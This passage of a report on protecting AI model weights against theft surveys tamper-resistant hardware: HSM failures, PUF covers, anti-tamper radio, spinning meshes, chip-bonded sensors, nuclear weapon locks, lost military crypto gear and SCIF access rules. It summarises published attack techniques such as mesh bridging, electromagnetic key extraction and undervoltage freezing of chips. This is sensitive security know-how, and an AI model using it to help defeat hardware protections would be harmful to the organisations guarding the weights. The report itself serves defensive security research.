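At least one company has applied level 4 protection to something larger than a card. *Private Machines*, a product page from the company's partner HashiCorp, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified at level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2. According to the certificate record for a related model, in sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, tampering with the enclosure immediately erases the module's secrets. The company is still active in this area, and NIST's December 2026 list of active certificates includes one for an ENFORCER R2, dated November 9. A certified server is encouraging for protecting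 AI hardware, but it is still much smaller than a rack of accelerators.

Certificates also expire. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, which covers the 4770, has a sunset date of September 21, 2026, when FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list. The move reflects the age of the standard and doesn't mean that anyone has found a flaw. A certificate's limits matter more than its expiry date. It applies to a particular combination of hardware and firmware, so an update needs a new validation. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) says that the program includes no reliability tests and offers no warranty.

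### How HSMs and payment terminals have failed

In some of the publicly known failures, the attacker got past the physical protection. *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) discusses a security module that banks used for Visa transactions. A service engineer could disable its tamper protection on one visit and extract the keys on the next. The banks weren't very worried, because they kept the modules under observation in computer rooms and closely controlled service visits. An AI data center would have to take the same precautions with anything technicians can open, and it has far more equipment and service visits.

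Payment terminals, where shoppers enter their PINs, are a second example. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), by Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson at the University of Cambridge, examined two models widely used in Britain. Both had tamper sensors and had passed security evaluations, but the researchers recorded card details and PINs without setting off the sensors. The sensors protected the terminals' keys reasonably well but did not fully cover a path that carried unencrypted card data. Tamper detection does little to protect secrets that travel along paths it doesn't cover, and a server full of accelerators has many more such paths than a payment terminal.

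A third physical attack is to measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions at close range. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed that he could recover signing keys from certain Infineon security chips this way. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small login device. Its maker, Yubico, said that older versions of its YubiHSM 2 were also affected. The YubiHSM 2 is a tiny USB device without anything like the 4758's battery-powered mesh.

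The best-known attack on the 4758 left its enclosure intact. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge found that an insider could make IBM's banking software on the card export its keys. The insider needed one ordinary permission and about 20 minutes with the card, followed by around two days of computing on a cheap circuit board. The software accepted each command as legitimate, and the weakness was in how the commands could be combined. No line in the mesh broke and no sensor tripped, so the card did not erase its keys. IBM later changed the software.

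Later software flaws have been worse. In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of the cryptocurrency security company Ledger described attacks on an HSM from a major manufacturer, some of which required no login. The attacks could retrieve all of the module's secrets remotely, so the enclosure again gave no protection. The researchers also installed modified firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates.

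It is hard to tell from these cases how often HSMs fail, because researchers publish their successes and manufacturers rarely publish anything. But the cases do suggest that an attacker facing a strong enclosure will look for flaws in the software instead. The 4758's banking software had to support so many commands that its designers could not foresee the consequences of every combination.

Supporters of HSMs can reasonably reply that the enclosures themselves have held up. The University of Cambridge's website about the attack, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, calls the card "a pretty secure device from a physical point of view" and says there was no known physical attack on it. Smith and Weingart had also tried to break their own design and failed. There is still no known public report of anyone physically defeating an enclosure certified at level 4.

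This is decent evidence about thieves and university laboratories, but much weaker evidence about states. An intelligence service that learned to open a level 4 enclosure would have strong reason to keep it secret, because its targets would replace their equipment if they found out. Weingart noted in 2000 that the US government had been working on the physical protection of computers for more than 25 years and that its results were still classified. Few people outside government have much reason to try, because every failed attempt ruins an expensive card and attacking the software has usually been easier.

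The enclosure's designers, Smith and Weingart, wrote that nobody had built a provably tamper-proof system, and they expected attackers and defenders to keep racing each other. Weingart thought any judgment about a device's physical security was valid only for a limited time and had to be repeated, and he expected a review of FIPS 140 every five years. FIPS 140-2 came out in 2001 and its successor in 2019.

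## Which newer sensors can guard a larger enclosure?

To protect weights in use, an enclosure has to hold at least one accelerator, and preferably a whole tray or rack. IBM's potted cards are much smaller, and their design is hard to enlarge. Researchers have tried deriving the key from the cover, filling a server's case with radio waves, and spinning the mesh around the computer. In November 2026 AMD announced another approach, a layer of sensors bonded to the chip.

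### Why potted modules stay small

A bigger module needs much more mesh because the manufacturer has to cover its entire surface with fine conductors. A typical rack server measuring 45 by 76 by 9 centimeters has a surface area of about 0.9 square meters, and a rack 60 centimeters wide, 120 deep and 220 high has more than 9 square meters.

A larger mesh also makes careful attacks harder to detect. An attacker can bridge a small patch with wire and remove the part of the mesh that no longer carries the signal. The bridge shortens the line, which lowers its resistance slightly. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) calculates that bridging a 5-millimeter square in a mesh 10 centimeters across changes the resistance by about 0.25%. In a single mesh around the whole server, the change would be about 0.003%. Designers can split the mesh into many shorter lines, but they have to connect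 and monitor every one.

For accelerators, heat is probably the most serious obstacle. Potting resin conducts heat poorly, and an air duct would need a hole in the mesh. Götte and Scheuermann worked through an example with a layer of "thermally conductive" epoxy 5 millimeters thick and 5 centimeters square. Each watt passing through it makes the chip 2°C hotter, so a chip that can be at most 60°C hotter than the surrounding air can use only 30 watts. A good processor cooler in direct contact with the chip adds about 0.1°C per watt, so the same limit allows 600 watts in theory. NVIDIA's H100 can draw 700 watts, which would make it 1,400°C hotter than the surrounding air if the heat had to pass through the epoxy.

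The battery also causes problems. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, write that it affects weight and robustness, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. They accept that battery-powered monitoring can detect and respond to an intrusion instantly. But a circuit that has to run for years on a small battery doesn't have the power for very sensitive measurements.

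Finally, the resin is permanent. When a memory chip fails inside it, the operator has to replace the whole module.

A larger enclosure is still possible, as Private Machines' level 4 server shows, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* found little public information about how the server's tamper protection works. The study also mentions rumors of more advanced US government projects, and suggests that engineers could adapt such defenses to AI accelerators if they can fit the defenses to the hardware's shape and remove the heat.

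### Covers that produce their own key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from random manufacturing variations in an object. A PUF cover uses variations in its mesh of conductors. The capacitance between neighboring conductors, meaning the amount of electric charge they can store, differs slightly from one pair to the next.

When the device starts, a circuit measures the capacitances and calculates a key from their pattern. That key decrypts the module's other keys, as described in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). The key does not exist while the device is off, so no battery is needed to protect it. Drilling through the cover changes the pattern, so the next startup should produce a wrong key.

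In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), Immler and colleagues built such a cover from standard flexible circuit boards, avoiding the specialized equipment that older enclosures needed. Götte and Scheuermann think a related design by Immler's group, with more than 30 separate conductors, should provide very strong protection, but they note that it can cover only a limited area of circuit board with fairly low-profile components, and that its precise measuring circuits are expensive.

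Temperature and humidity also change the capacitances, so the device needs error correction to derive the same key each time. Error correction strong enough to handle these changes may also correct for the effect of a small hole, leaving the tampering undetected. *The Wiretap Channel* treats this conflict as the central design problem.

The conflict between correcting errors and detecting holes may get worse in a larger cover. Suppose a cover has 250 measuring points and the device can correct errors in 5% of them. A hole that spoils ten points would go unnoticed. With 2,500 points, a hole that spoils a hundred would also go unnoticed. Designers could divide the cover into sections and require a correct reading from each, but this would require more measuring circuits.

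PUF covers would be most useful for hardware that is switched off, such as a new accelerator that spends weeks in a warehouse or on a ship. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using them to avoid batteries in protected AI chips, and *Technical Options* proposes embedding the mesh in the wall of an enclosure. Both proposals date from 2025, and neither includes a working enclosure for an accelerator.

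A running accelerator is harder to protect because the key and the weights are both in memory once the cover has produced the key. The circuit has to keep measuring the mesh and erase the memory if the pattern changes. An attacker might cut the power first and then break in before the memory loses its contents, especially if they can chill it to slow the loss. A device without a battery would at least need a capacitor with enough energy for a final erasure.

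### Radio waves inside the case

An anti-tamper radio detects intrusion without a mesh. Two antennas sit inside a metal case, and one transmits to the other over a wide range of frequencies. The waves bounce off the walls, circuit boards and cables, so the receiving antenna picks up echoes that reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel out at others. This pattern depends on the position of everything in the case, so inserting even a thin needle changes it.

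Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested this idea with a robot that lowered needles through holes in a lid. The system first records a reference pattern while the operator knows that the case is intact. It then repeats the measurement and compares the two patterns one frequency at a time. If the signal's strength was *a* in the reference and is *b* now, the difference is

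*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

The value *d* is 0 if the strength has not changed and approaches 1 as the change grows. A signal that drops by half gives 0.2. The formula depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so weak frequencies count as much as strong ones. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

In an empty aluminum box 60 centimeters long, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once it was 16 millimeters deep. The first centimeter was a blind zone because radio fields are weak next to a metal wall, so an attacker may be able to reach parts close to the wall unnoticed. Staat and colleagues suspected that the underside of a server's main circuit board would be in such a zone.

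In a more realistic test, the researchers monitored a working Dell server for ten days. The processor's load alternated between 0 and 100% about every three hours, and its temperature changed by more than 20°C. At first the readings rose and fell with the load. The researchers then took 300 readings of the untouched server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most, which made needles much easier to distinguish from ordinary changes.

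The detection threshold was set just high enough to avoid all false alarms. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected a 1-millimeter needle, inserted 4 centimeters deep, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 of those positions.

These results are impressive for two antennas, but they somewhat overstate the system's performance. The team left out 53 of the 170 positions the needle could reach in the server, and nearly all of those were in a region the antennas hardly covered. More antennas could help there. The researchers could also choose the threshold after seeing ten days of untampered readings, while an operator has to choose it in advance.

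The radio was also slow, taking about 250 milliseconds per reading with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips. The team averaged ten readings at a time, so a full average would take 2.5 or 7 seconds, which may be long enough for a needle to reach a circuit. Staat and colleagues had not tried to optimize the speed. They suggested that an attacker might use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less than solid metal.

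Like a conventional mesh, the radio needs a battery to keep monitoring the case when the server is unplugged, and it has to treat any loss of power as tampering. But technicians can open the case for repairs, which they can't do with a potted mesh. Before they record a new reference, someone has to check the inside, as with a resealed tray.

### Fans and forged signals

Two weaknesses of the original radio system led to a successor. An attacker could build a replica of the server, measure how a needle changes the signal, and transmit a second signal that cancels the change, as noise-canceling headphones do. The system also needed 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, so it could interfere with other services and break radio regulations.

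In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. A controller can change how radio waves bounce around the case by setting each reflector to one of two states, which gives about 18 billion billion possible settings. If the current setting is secret, an attacker doesn't know which signal to send.

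The researchers simulated this attack using real measurements. At the frequencies where the reflectors had the most effect, the system missed fewer than 10% of the needles, even when the attacker sent the canceling signal that worked best on average. The simulation favored the attacker by allowing the signal to be injected straight into the receiver. Still, an attacker who gets several tries might accept a 10% chance of going undetected.

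The reflectors also helped reduce the effect of fans. The team used only 20 megahertz of spectrum, about the width of an ordinary Wi-Fi channel, and inserted a 0.3-millimeter needle 2 centimeters deep at 250 positions. They compared random reflector settings with one chosen to reduce the fan's effect.

| Fan and alarm threshold | Random settings: false alarms | Random settings: needles missed | Chosen setting: false alarms | Chosen setting: needles missed |
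|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% | 0% | 25% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, new threshold | 0% | 77% | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, switching on one fan made the system either raise constant false alarms or miss three needles in four. The chosen setting removed most of the fan's effect, but the system still missed about one needle in five. In a separate test with the full 7 gigahertz, the radio missed none at the same depth.

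A false-alarm rate of 2.4% is also far too high for a system that erases its own keys. At one reading per second, it would cause about 2,000 false alarms a day. The new threshold produced none in around 250 readings, but with so few readings the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The ten-day server test is much better evidence that a radio can run for long periods without false alarms.

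The two improvements don't yet work together, because security requires random settings and reducing the fan's effect requires a carefully chosen one. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest finding many good settings and switching among them at random, but they left this to future work. They also kept the measuring equipment outside the computer, where an attacker could reach it.

Servers full of accelerators would be a new environment for the radio. Liquid cooling would remove many of the fans, but the hardware produces far more heat than the Dell server did, and heat makes metal parts expand. Neither team tested how the cold, vibration and knocks of shipping affect the reference pattern.

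### A spinning mesh

Götte and Scheuermann, at the Berlin research institute HIIG, wanted to make a cheap, coarse mesh as secure as an expensive one by spinning it. In their inertial HSM, the mesh rotates around a stationary computer at 500 to 1,000 revolutions per minute, so an attacker can't simply hold a probe or soldering iron against it.

An attacker would try to stop the mesh first. To detect this, the rotating part carries an accelerometer, which measures the outward acceleration *a* = *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the speed of rotation and *r* the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and a distance of 10 centimeters, the acceleration is more than 100 times gravity. Halving the speed reduces the acceleration to a quarter, which even a basic sensor can detect.

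The attacker could instead try to rotate along with the mesh, which Götte and Scheuermann call the "swivel chair attack". They estimate that a person can't withstand more than about 20 times gravity for longer than a few seconds. A robot could withstand more, but to stay over the same 5-millimeter patch for ten seconds, it would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 50 parts per million while disabling the mesh and cutting a hole in it.

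They consider such a robot infeasible because even ordinary soldering takes so much manual skill. That argument is reasonable for criminals but weaker for a state service, which can buy the same device and spend years building a machine to attack it. The service might also prefer to attack near the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and has an opening for the shaft to pass through. A second rotating disc inside the first would make this opening harder to use, but would add another moving part and another monitoring circuit.

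The main attraction for AI hardware is cooling. The mesh only has to sweep over every part of the surface in each turn, so it can consist of strips with gaps that let air flow through to an ordinary heatsink. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a turn takes 60 milliseconds, so a strip would soon hit any tool pushed through a gap. Götte and Scheuermann expect the design to allow 10 to 100 times as much computing power as a conventional HSM. They estimated this from the properties of ordinary coolers and did not test it with a powerful processor.

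Their prototype had room for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers. It spun at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute, but vibrated so much that they had to clamp it to a workbench. A lamp shining on solar cells powered the rotating circuit, and infrared light carried its data. The accelerometer's readings closely matched the theory. However, the team tested the prototype without the mesh's vertical strips and did not try to break into it.

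The mesh has to keep turning whenever there are secrets inside, even during a power cut or on a delivery truck. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that the motor would need at most about 10 watts. A large laptop battery could supply that for ten hours, so a two-day delivery would take five to ten of them. Earthquakes and passing trains are unlikely to cause false alarms. The ground acceleration in Japan's 2011 earthquake was about 0.3 times gravity, which is small compared with the normal reading of 100 times gravity.

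The bearings would probably wear out first, and dust could block the infrared link. But the accelerometer can also detect the vibrations of a failing bearing, so the device could move its secrets to a spare before it stops. A technician can take the device apart and repair it like a normal server. To keep an attacker from exploiting the repair, Götte and Scheuermann suggest giving the technician a cryptographic token that allows a shutdown only during a set period, perhaps with independent witnesses present.

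Size is a bigger problem, because a flat server fits badly inside a spinning cylinder. The Dell server from the radio test is 9 centimeters high, but a mesh turning around the server's long axis would need a diameter of at least 46 centimeters, so each server would take up five times as much height in a rack. A mesh around an entire rack would be more than 1.3 meters across. To produce 100 times gravity at its edge, it would have to turn about 365 times per minute, and the edge would move at more than 90 kilometers per hour. All the rack's power, network and coolant lines would have to pass through the shaft.

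### Sensors bonded to the chip

The smallest enclosure covers only the chip. Chipmakers usually mount powerful processors face down, with the wiring toward the circuit board and the back of the silicon toward the cooler. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an attacker who removes the cooler can observe the circuits through the back of the chip while they are running.

Researchers have shown that this works on older AMD FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers configure by loading a file. According to AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), an attacker could use light to recover the readable contents of an encrypted configuration file. AMD replied that attacks through the back of the chip were outside the threat model for those products, and advised customers to keep their systems closed. In September, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration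 Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) recommended that customers at higher risk consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

Sensors built into a chip can also be too slow. In an attack called Chypnosis, the attacker suddenly lowers the supply voltage far enough to stop the chip but not enough to erase its memory. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* explains that the voltage monitor in the tested FPGA could not react in time to clear the memory. The attacker then has unlimited time to read the memory.

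AMD announced its Versal tamper-resistant devices on November 12, 2026. Each has a second piece of silicon, the protection die, bonded to the back of the main one. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the press release, the die covers the entire back of the device and contains sensors that detect physical attacks. If someone tampers with the die or removes it, the device won't start. AMD also improved the detection of sudden voltage changes, including ones that affect two power supplies at once.

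A device can protect stored keys by refusing to start, but weights in a running accelerator must be erased immediately when an attack is detected. In its announcement, AMD promises that the die will detect attacks but gives no details of how a running device would respond or how quickly.

The new devices combine ordinary processor cores, reconfigurable circuits and small AI engines, and perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100, a data center GPU from 2022, performs at least five times as many. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the target markets as defense, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data center networking. In an AI data center, such a chip could more plausibly guard keys or limit outgoing data than run a large model.

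Chipmakers might later use the same technique in accelerators. The protection die would sit between the processor and its cooler, so all the heat would have to pass through it. That may be tolerable, since silicon conducts heat about a hundred times better than the epoxy in Götte and Scheuermann's example. Protecting memory is harder, because an accelerator keeps most of its weights in separate memory chips beside the processor, and a die on the back of the processor doesn't cover them. *Technical Options* notes that a boundary around the chip alone should ideally be combined with encryption of all data that leaves the chip.

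### How the four compare

The table lists what each design has achieved so far, except where it gives an estimate or a plan.

| Design | Volume protected | Cooling | Power needs | Response time | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUF cover | One circuit board with low components | Heat has to pass through the cover | None when off; measuring circuit when running | No key exists when off; when running, depends on the measuring circuit | Research prototypes |
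| Anti-tamper radio | A rack server or desktop computer, with blind zones | Ordinary fans, which can reduce sensitivity | Constant, with a battery | 0.25 to 0.7 seconds per reading, before averaging | Laboratory prototypes from 2021 and 2025 |
| Inertial HSM | One or two Raspberry Pis | Air flows through gaps in the mesh | Constant; about 10 watts for the motor (estimate) | Status message every 0.01 seconds (plan); prototype took 10 readings per second | Workbench prototype from 2021 |
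| AMD's protection die | The back of one chip | Heat has to pass through the die | Not announced | Blocks startup; speed of detection not announced | Samples due in late 2027, production in early 2028 |

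## How are weapons and military electronics protected after capture?

Armed forces expect to lose some of their equipment to enemies who can study it for years in state laboratories. Model weights face a similar threat, so the military's experience is relevant. Much of that experience is secret, but the public record includes two well-documented disasters.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, the circuits that prepare the weapon to fire do not work. By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Western Europe to deter a Soviet invasion, and had assigned some of them to allied forces. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the locks were originally introduced because of doubts about those allies. Greece and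 Turkey, for example, were bitter rivals.

In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons in NATO commands. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, from easiest to hardest. A lock might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to a foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against the deranged person and would deter the troops. It could not fully protect a seized weapon, because that required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, which needed more development. He put the cost of equipping everything at $23.4 million.

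The military strongly opposed locks on its weapons at first. Officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. According to Bellovin, the generals changed their minds because they could place locked weapons closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, and a thief with a simple machine could soon try them all, so the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. With a limit of ten tries, for example, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. An encrypted file of weights needs a much longer key because it can't limit guesses in this way. A thief can copy the file freely and attack the copies on their own computers.

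A thief may try to bypass the code by reaching the circuits behind the lock. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared this to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". As far as he can reconstruct it, the general principle is to interrupt something the weapon needs to detonate and to enclose that interruption in a tamper-resistant skin. The secret needed to arm the weapon is kept elsewhere, so taking the lock apart doesn't reveal it.

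The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes two further protections. Command disablement lets the people guarding a weapon disable critical parts of it. Active protection systems may detect tampering and disable those parts automatically. A thief who attempts a bypass should therefore end up with a broken weapon, but would still have its nuclear material and could study its design. The manual says that a PAL *delays* unauthorized use. Bellovin thinks that the early PALs were difficult but possible to bypass, and that the newest apparently cannot be bypassed.

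Kennedy's order took a long time to carry out. Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and that the launch code for US-based strategic missiles around that time was 00000000. Owners who care more about readiness than security can easily undermine their own locks, and a company that loses money whenever its servers are down will be tempted to do the same.

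### Delaying reverse engineering

The United States also worries about what an enemy could learn by taking apart a radar or a missile. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last amended in 2020, defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical information in US defense systems. It aims to make it harder for others to copy the technology, alter the system or develop countermeasures. The policy covers exports as well as equipment that US forces might lose, and the Air Force has to confirm that a system meets the requirements before it goes abroad. The level of protection depends on how exposed the system will be and how much damage a compromise would do. People independent of each weapons program evaluate the protection.

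Delay is a sensible goal for a radar because its maker can improve the design while the enemy is still working out the old one. AI models also go out of date, so delaying a thief by two years would be very valuable. But reverse engineers who open a device still have to spend a long time understanding it before they can copy it, whereas someone who gets into a server can copy the weights and run the model without understanding them.

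In 2008 the US government's audit office, GAO, reported that the department had given no department-wide direction for implementing the policy. Program managers had trouble identifying which technologies were critical and deciding how much protection was enough. An AI company already knows that its model weights are critical, but it would still have to decide how much protection they need.

### The Pueblo and the EP-3

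On January 23, 1968, North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, a US Navy intelligence ship. The crew had been told to prepare to destroy their secrets, but did not start until the North Koreans opened fire. That left them 20 to 40 minutes to do it, according to the National Security Agency's declassified *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*.

They burned papers in two or three trash cans and stuffed others into weighted bags to throw overboard. When the weighted bags ran out, they used laundry bags and mattress covers, but only one bag went over the side. The NSA estimated that North Korea obtained 50 to 80% of the classified documents. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, these included a record of 7,000 to 8,000 intelligence messages, whose loss a joint intelligence team judged a major compromise.

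The equipment survived even better. The crew attacked it with fire axes and sledgehammers but damaged only about 5% of it beyond repair. Battering the front panels jammed the machines in their racks, so the crew couldn't pull them out to reach the important parts.

The NSA was much less worried about the ship's encryption machines, because they were of little use without the keys. It rated the threat from their loss as "zero to minimal". But the Pueblo was carrying keys from November and December 1967 that the crew should already have destroyed. Anyone who had recorded US messages in those months could now read them, and the NSA thought the Soviet Union probably had the means to do so. A few days after the capture, a North Korean plane flew to Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, which US officials suspected came from the ship, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union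 also got keys from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling them around that time.

A collision between a Chinese fighter and an EP-3 surveillance plane tested the US Navy's procedures again on April 1, 2001. The damaged plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later, and the crew stayed on board for about another 25 minutes. *EP-3E Collision* (2001), the official assessment by the Cryptologic Assessment Team, concluded that the crew had had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the plane. The assessment became public with The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

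The crew didn't manage it, and only one of the 24 had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight. The plane had no shredder, and the main tool was a blunt fire axe about 16 inches long. Someone smashed equipment with the metal box that held the codebooks, and the box sprang open and scattered its contents. Others expected to come down in the sea, so they stowed an undamaged laptop full of signal-analysis software in the galley.

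A separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew's performance, CBS News reported, while the Cryptologic Assessment Team called their protection of classified material poor. Both called for more drills. The team also blamed the organizations that had sent the crew out untrained, and noted that everyone on board was in some degree of shock.

The encryption devices did far better than the laptops. The crew zeroized all sixteen left on the plane, overwriting each 128-bit key several times, which the team considered completely effective. The crew had also thrown out an estimated 95% of the paper keys and codebooks. US authorities replaced the rest within 15 hours, except for a GPS key with 250,000 users, which took until April 12.

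The team attributed this success to design. Designers of US encryption devices assume from the start that an enemy will eventually get hold of the devices, while the people responsible for the surveillance equipment had assumed that crews would always protect or destroy it. The team recommended moving toward encryption and rapid overwriting for the surveillance equipment too.

Both cases are good evidence for erasing a small key rather than smashing a large machine. They also favor automatic erasure, which doesn't depend on the crew's training or on orders being heard correctly. But automatic erasure can disable communications the crew still needs. In the rush to destroy sensitive material, the EP-3's crew cut the power to a secure radio and lost contact with their commanders. They had not yet zeroized its encryption device, so after landing they could retune the radio and call for help.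 A circuit that erased the key at the moment of collision would have left them without secure contact.

### Enclosures for arms inspections

Arms-control inspectors have to leave equipment with the state they are checking. A radiation detector may stand unattended in the host state's building for months. The inspectors worry that the host will alter it to give false readings, and the host worries that it will record secrets.

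A tamper-indicating enclosure is meant to show whether anyone has interfered with such a device. *Visually Obvious Tamper-indicating Enclosure Based On O2-sensitivity* (Smartt and Corbin, 2020) explains that a seal protects a lid or a door, whereas an enclosure protects the whole surface. An intruder can drill through the back of a sealed box and leave the seal on the front intact. Some enclosures use sensors that send a signal when someone breaks through. An inspector has to examine the surface of others, such as anodized aluminum boxes, and may miss a skillful repair.

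Sandia has been developing a material that makes damage obvious. The project's final report, *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response*, compares it to bruised skin that never heals, because piercing the surface produces a colorful mark that an intruder cannot repair. Inspectors can see the mark without instruments, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. By February 2024 the team had made entire enclosures from color-changing material but was still considering whether to seek funding for field tests, according to Sandia Lab News (2024).

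An enclosure like this could suit accelerators in shipment or monitoring devices that rival states install in each other's data centers. Like a seal, it could not stop someone from stealing weights while they are in use.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The main difference between a locked weapon and a server is where the secret is kept. A weapon can be stored for decades without the code that arms it, and its guards can keep that code elsewhere. A running server contains readable weights, so it resembles a weapon whose code has already been entered.

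Disabling a captured weapon keeps the thief from using it unless they can rebuild it, but disabling a stolen server protects the weights only if nobody has already copied them. The Navy could limit the damage from the EP-3's capture by issuing new keys, because the lost keys could then decrypt only past messages. Changing keys does not stop a stolen model from working.

A thief who defeats the lock on one warhead gets only that warhead. But a company may have thousands of identical copies of a model in service, and a thief who gets one can make as many more as they like, so the protection has to hold on every machine.

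Nuclear weapons are also much easier to enclose than AI servers. The United States has a few thousand warheads, which specialists open rarely and under guard, while a single large data center may have tens of thousands of server trays that regularly need repair. A warhead in storage gives off little heat, so its casing needs no vents, but eight H100 GPUs give off up to 5.6 kilowatts.

An AI company could use a more sensitive tamper trigger than an army could, because a false alarm would do less harm. A false alarm that disables a weapon may leave an army without it in a war, which is what the generals feared in 1962. A server that wrongly erases its weights can load them again once someone has checked it, provided the response destroys only data. Some researchers have proposed destroying GPUs too, which would make mistakes far more expensive. The trigger would still be too sensitive if false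 alarms took too many servers out of service.

### What is still secret

Bellovin has never had a security clearance. He searched libraries and requested government documents but still concluded that he knew nothing definite about how PALs work, so his designs are informed guesses. The Department of Defense's manual on use control cites three further directives whose numbers mark them as secret, and the department's anti-tamper program has its own classification rules.

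The official history also has gaps. Stevens (2001) wrote two versions of *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, and the classified one includes more detail and the outcomes of some contentious events. The public version's list of figures mentions specialists in simulating adversaries between 1961 and 1981, so Sandia presumably attacked its own designs, but the public can't see how often the attacks worked.

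Outsiders therefore can't judge how long a modern PAL or anti-tamper coating would resist a foreign laboratory, how often one is triggered by mistake, or whether an enemy has ever defeated one. Governments have reason to hide their successes and failures. IFP's proposal that the US government share some of this technology with AI companies may well be good, but the companies would also need to see the test results, including any from hardware that runs as hot as theirs.

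## What do guarded rooms and monitored cages add?

A monitored cage is a locked enclosure around a group of racks, monitored by sensors, cameras and guards. Technicians can open it, do their work and lock it again, whereas opening an IBM HSM destroys it. A cage also suits any hardware, because it doesn't have to wrap around the chips or carry away their heat. However, people have to judge its alarms. An HSM erases its keys automatically, but when a cage door opens unexpectedly, someone has to investigate whether the cause is a thief, a technician or a faulty switch.

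### From the fence to the rack

Some of the most detailed public rules for layers like these cover SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle intelligence secrets. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) sets out how well many of the locks and sensors must work.

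An intruder would normally meet a fence and then a guarded entrance. High-security buildings often add a mantrap, a small space between two doors. The second door stays locked until the first has closed, which makes it hard to slip in behind an employee. Badges can be borrowed, so an automatic entry system for a SCIF has to check two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. It may wrongly admit at most one unauthorized person in 10,000 and wrongly reject at most one authorized person in 1,000.

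The cage and the rack doors come after the mantrap, and a switch on each door can report when someone opens it. In a SCIF, the switch has to trigger before the door has opened further than its own thickness, usually less than two inches. To test a motion sensor, someone takes four steps at one step per second, pauses and repeats the walk. The sensor passes if it detects at least three out of every four walks. The test doesn't cover an intruder who moves much more slowly.

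Motion sensors are useful only in empty rooms. SCIF staff arm the alarm system when the last person leaves. While people are working, only the emergency exits and the tamper switches on the alarm equipment have to stay armed. A big data center has technicians on site day and night, so its motion sensors would be off much of the time. Door switches on cages and racks are more practical there, because the operator can keep them armed everywhere except where someone has a work order.

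Cameras let guards check an alarm without walking to it, and the footage serves as a record. Access logs show whose badge opened a door but not who was carrying it, so investigators need both the logs and the footage.

The last layer is a rule that nobody may be alone with the racks, so an attacker has to recruit two people or fool one of them. The rule is expensive because keeping two people in one area around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

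### The rules for intelligence rooms and the SL5 draft

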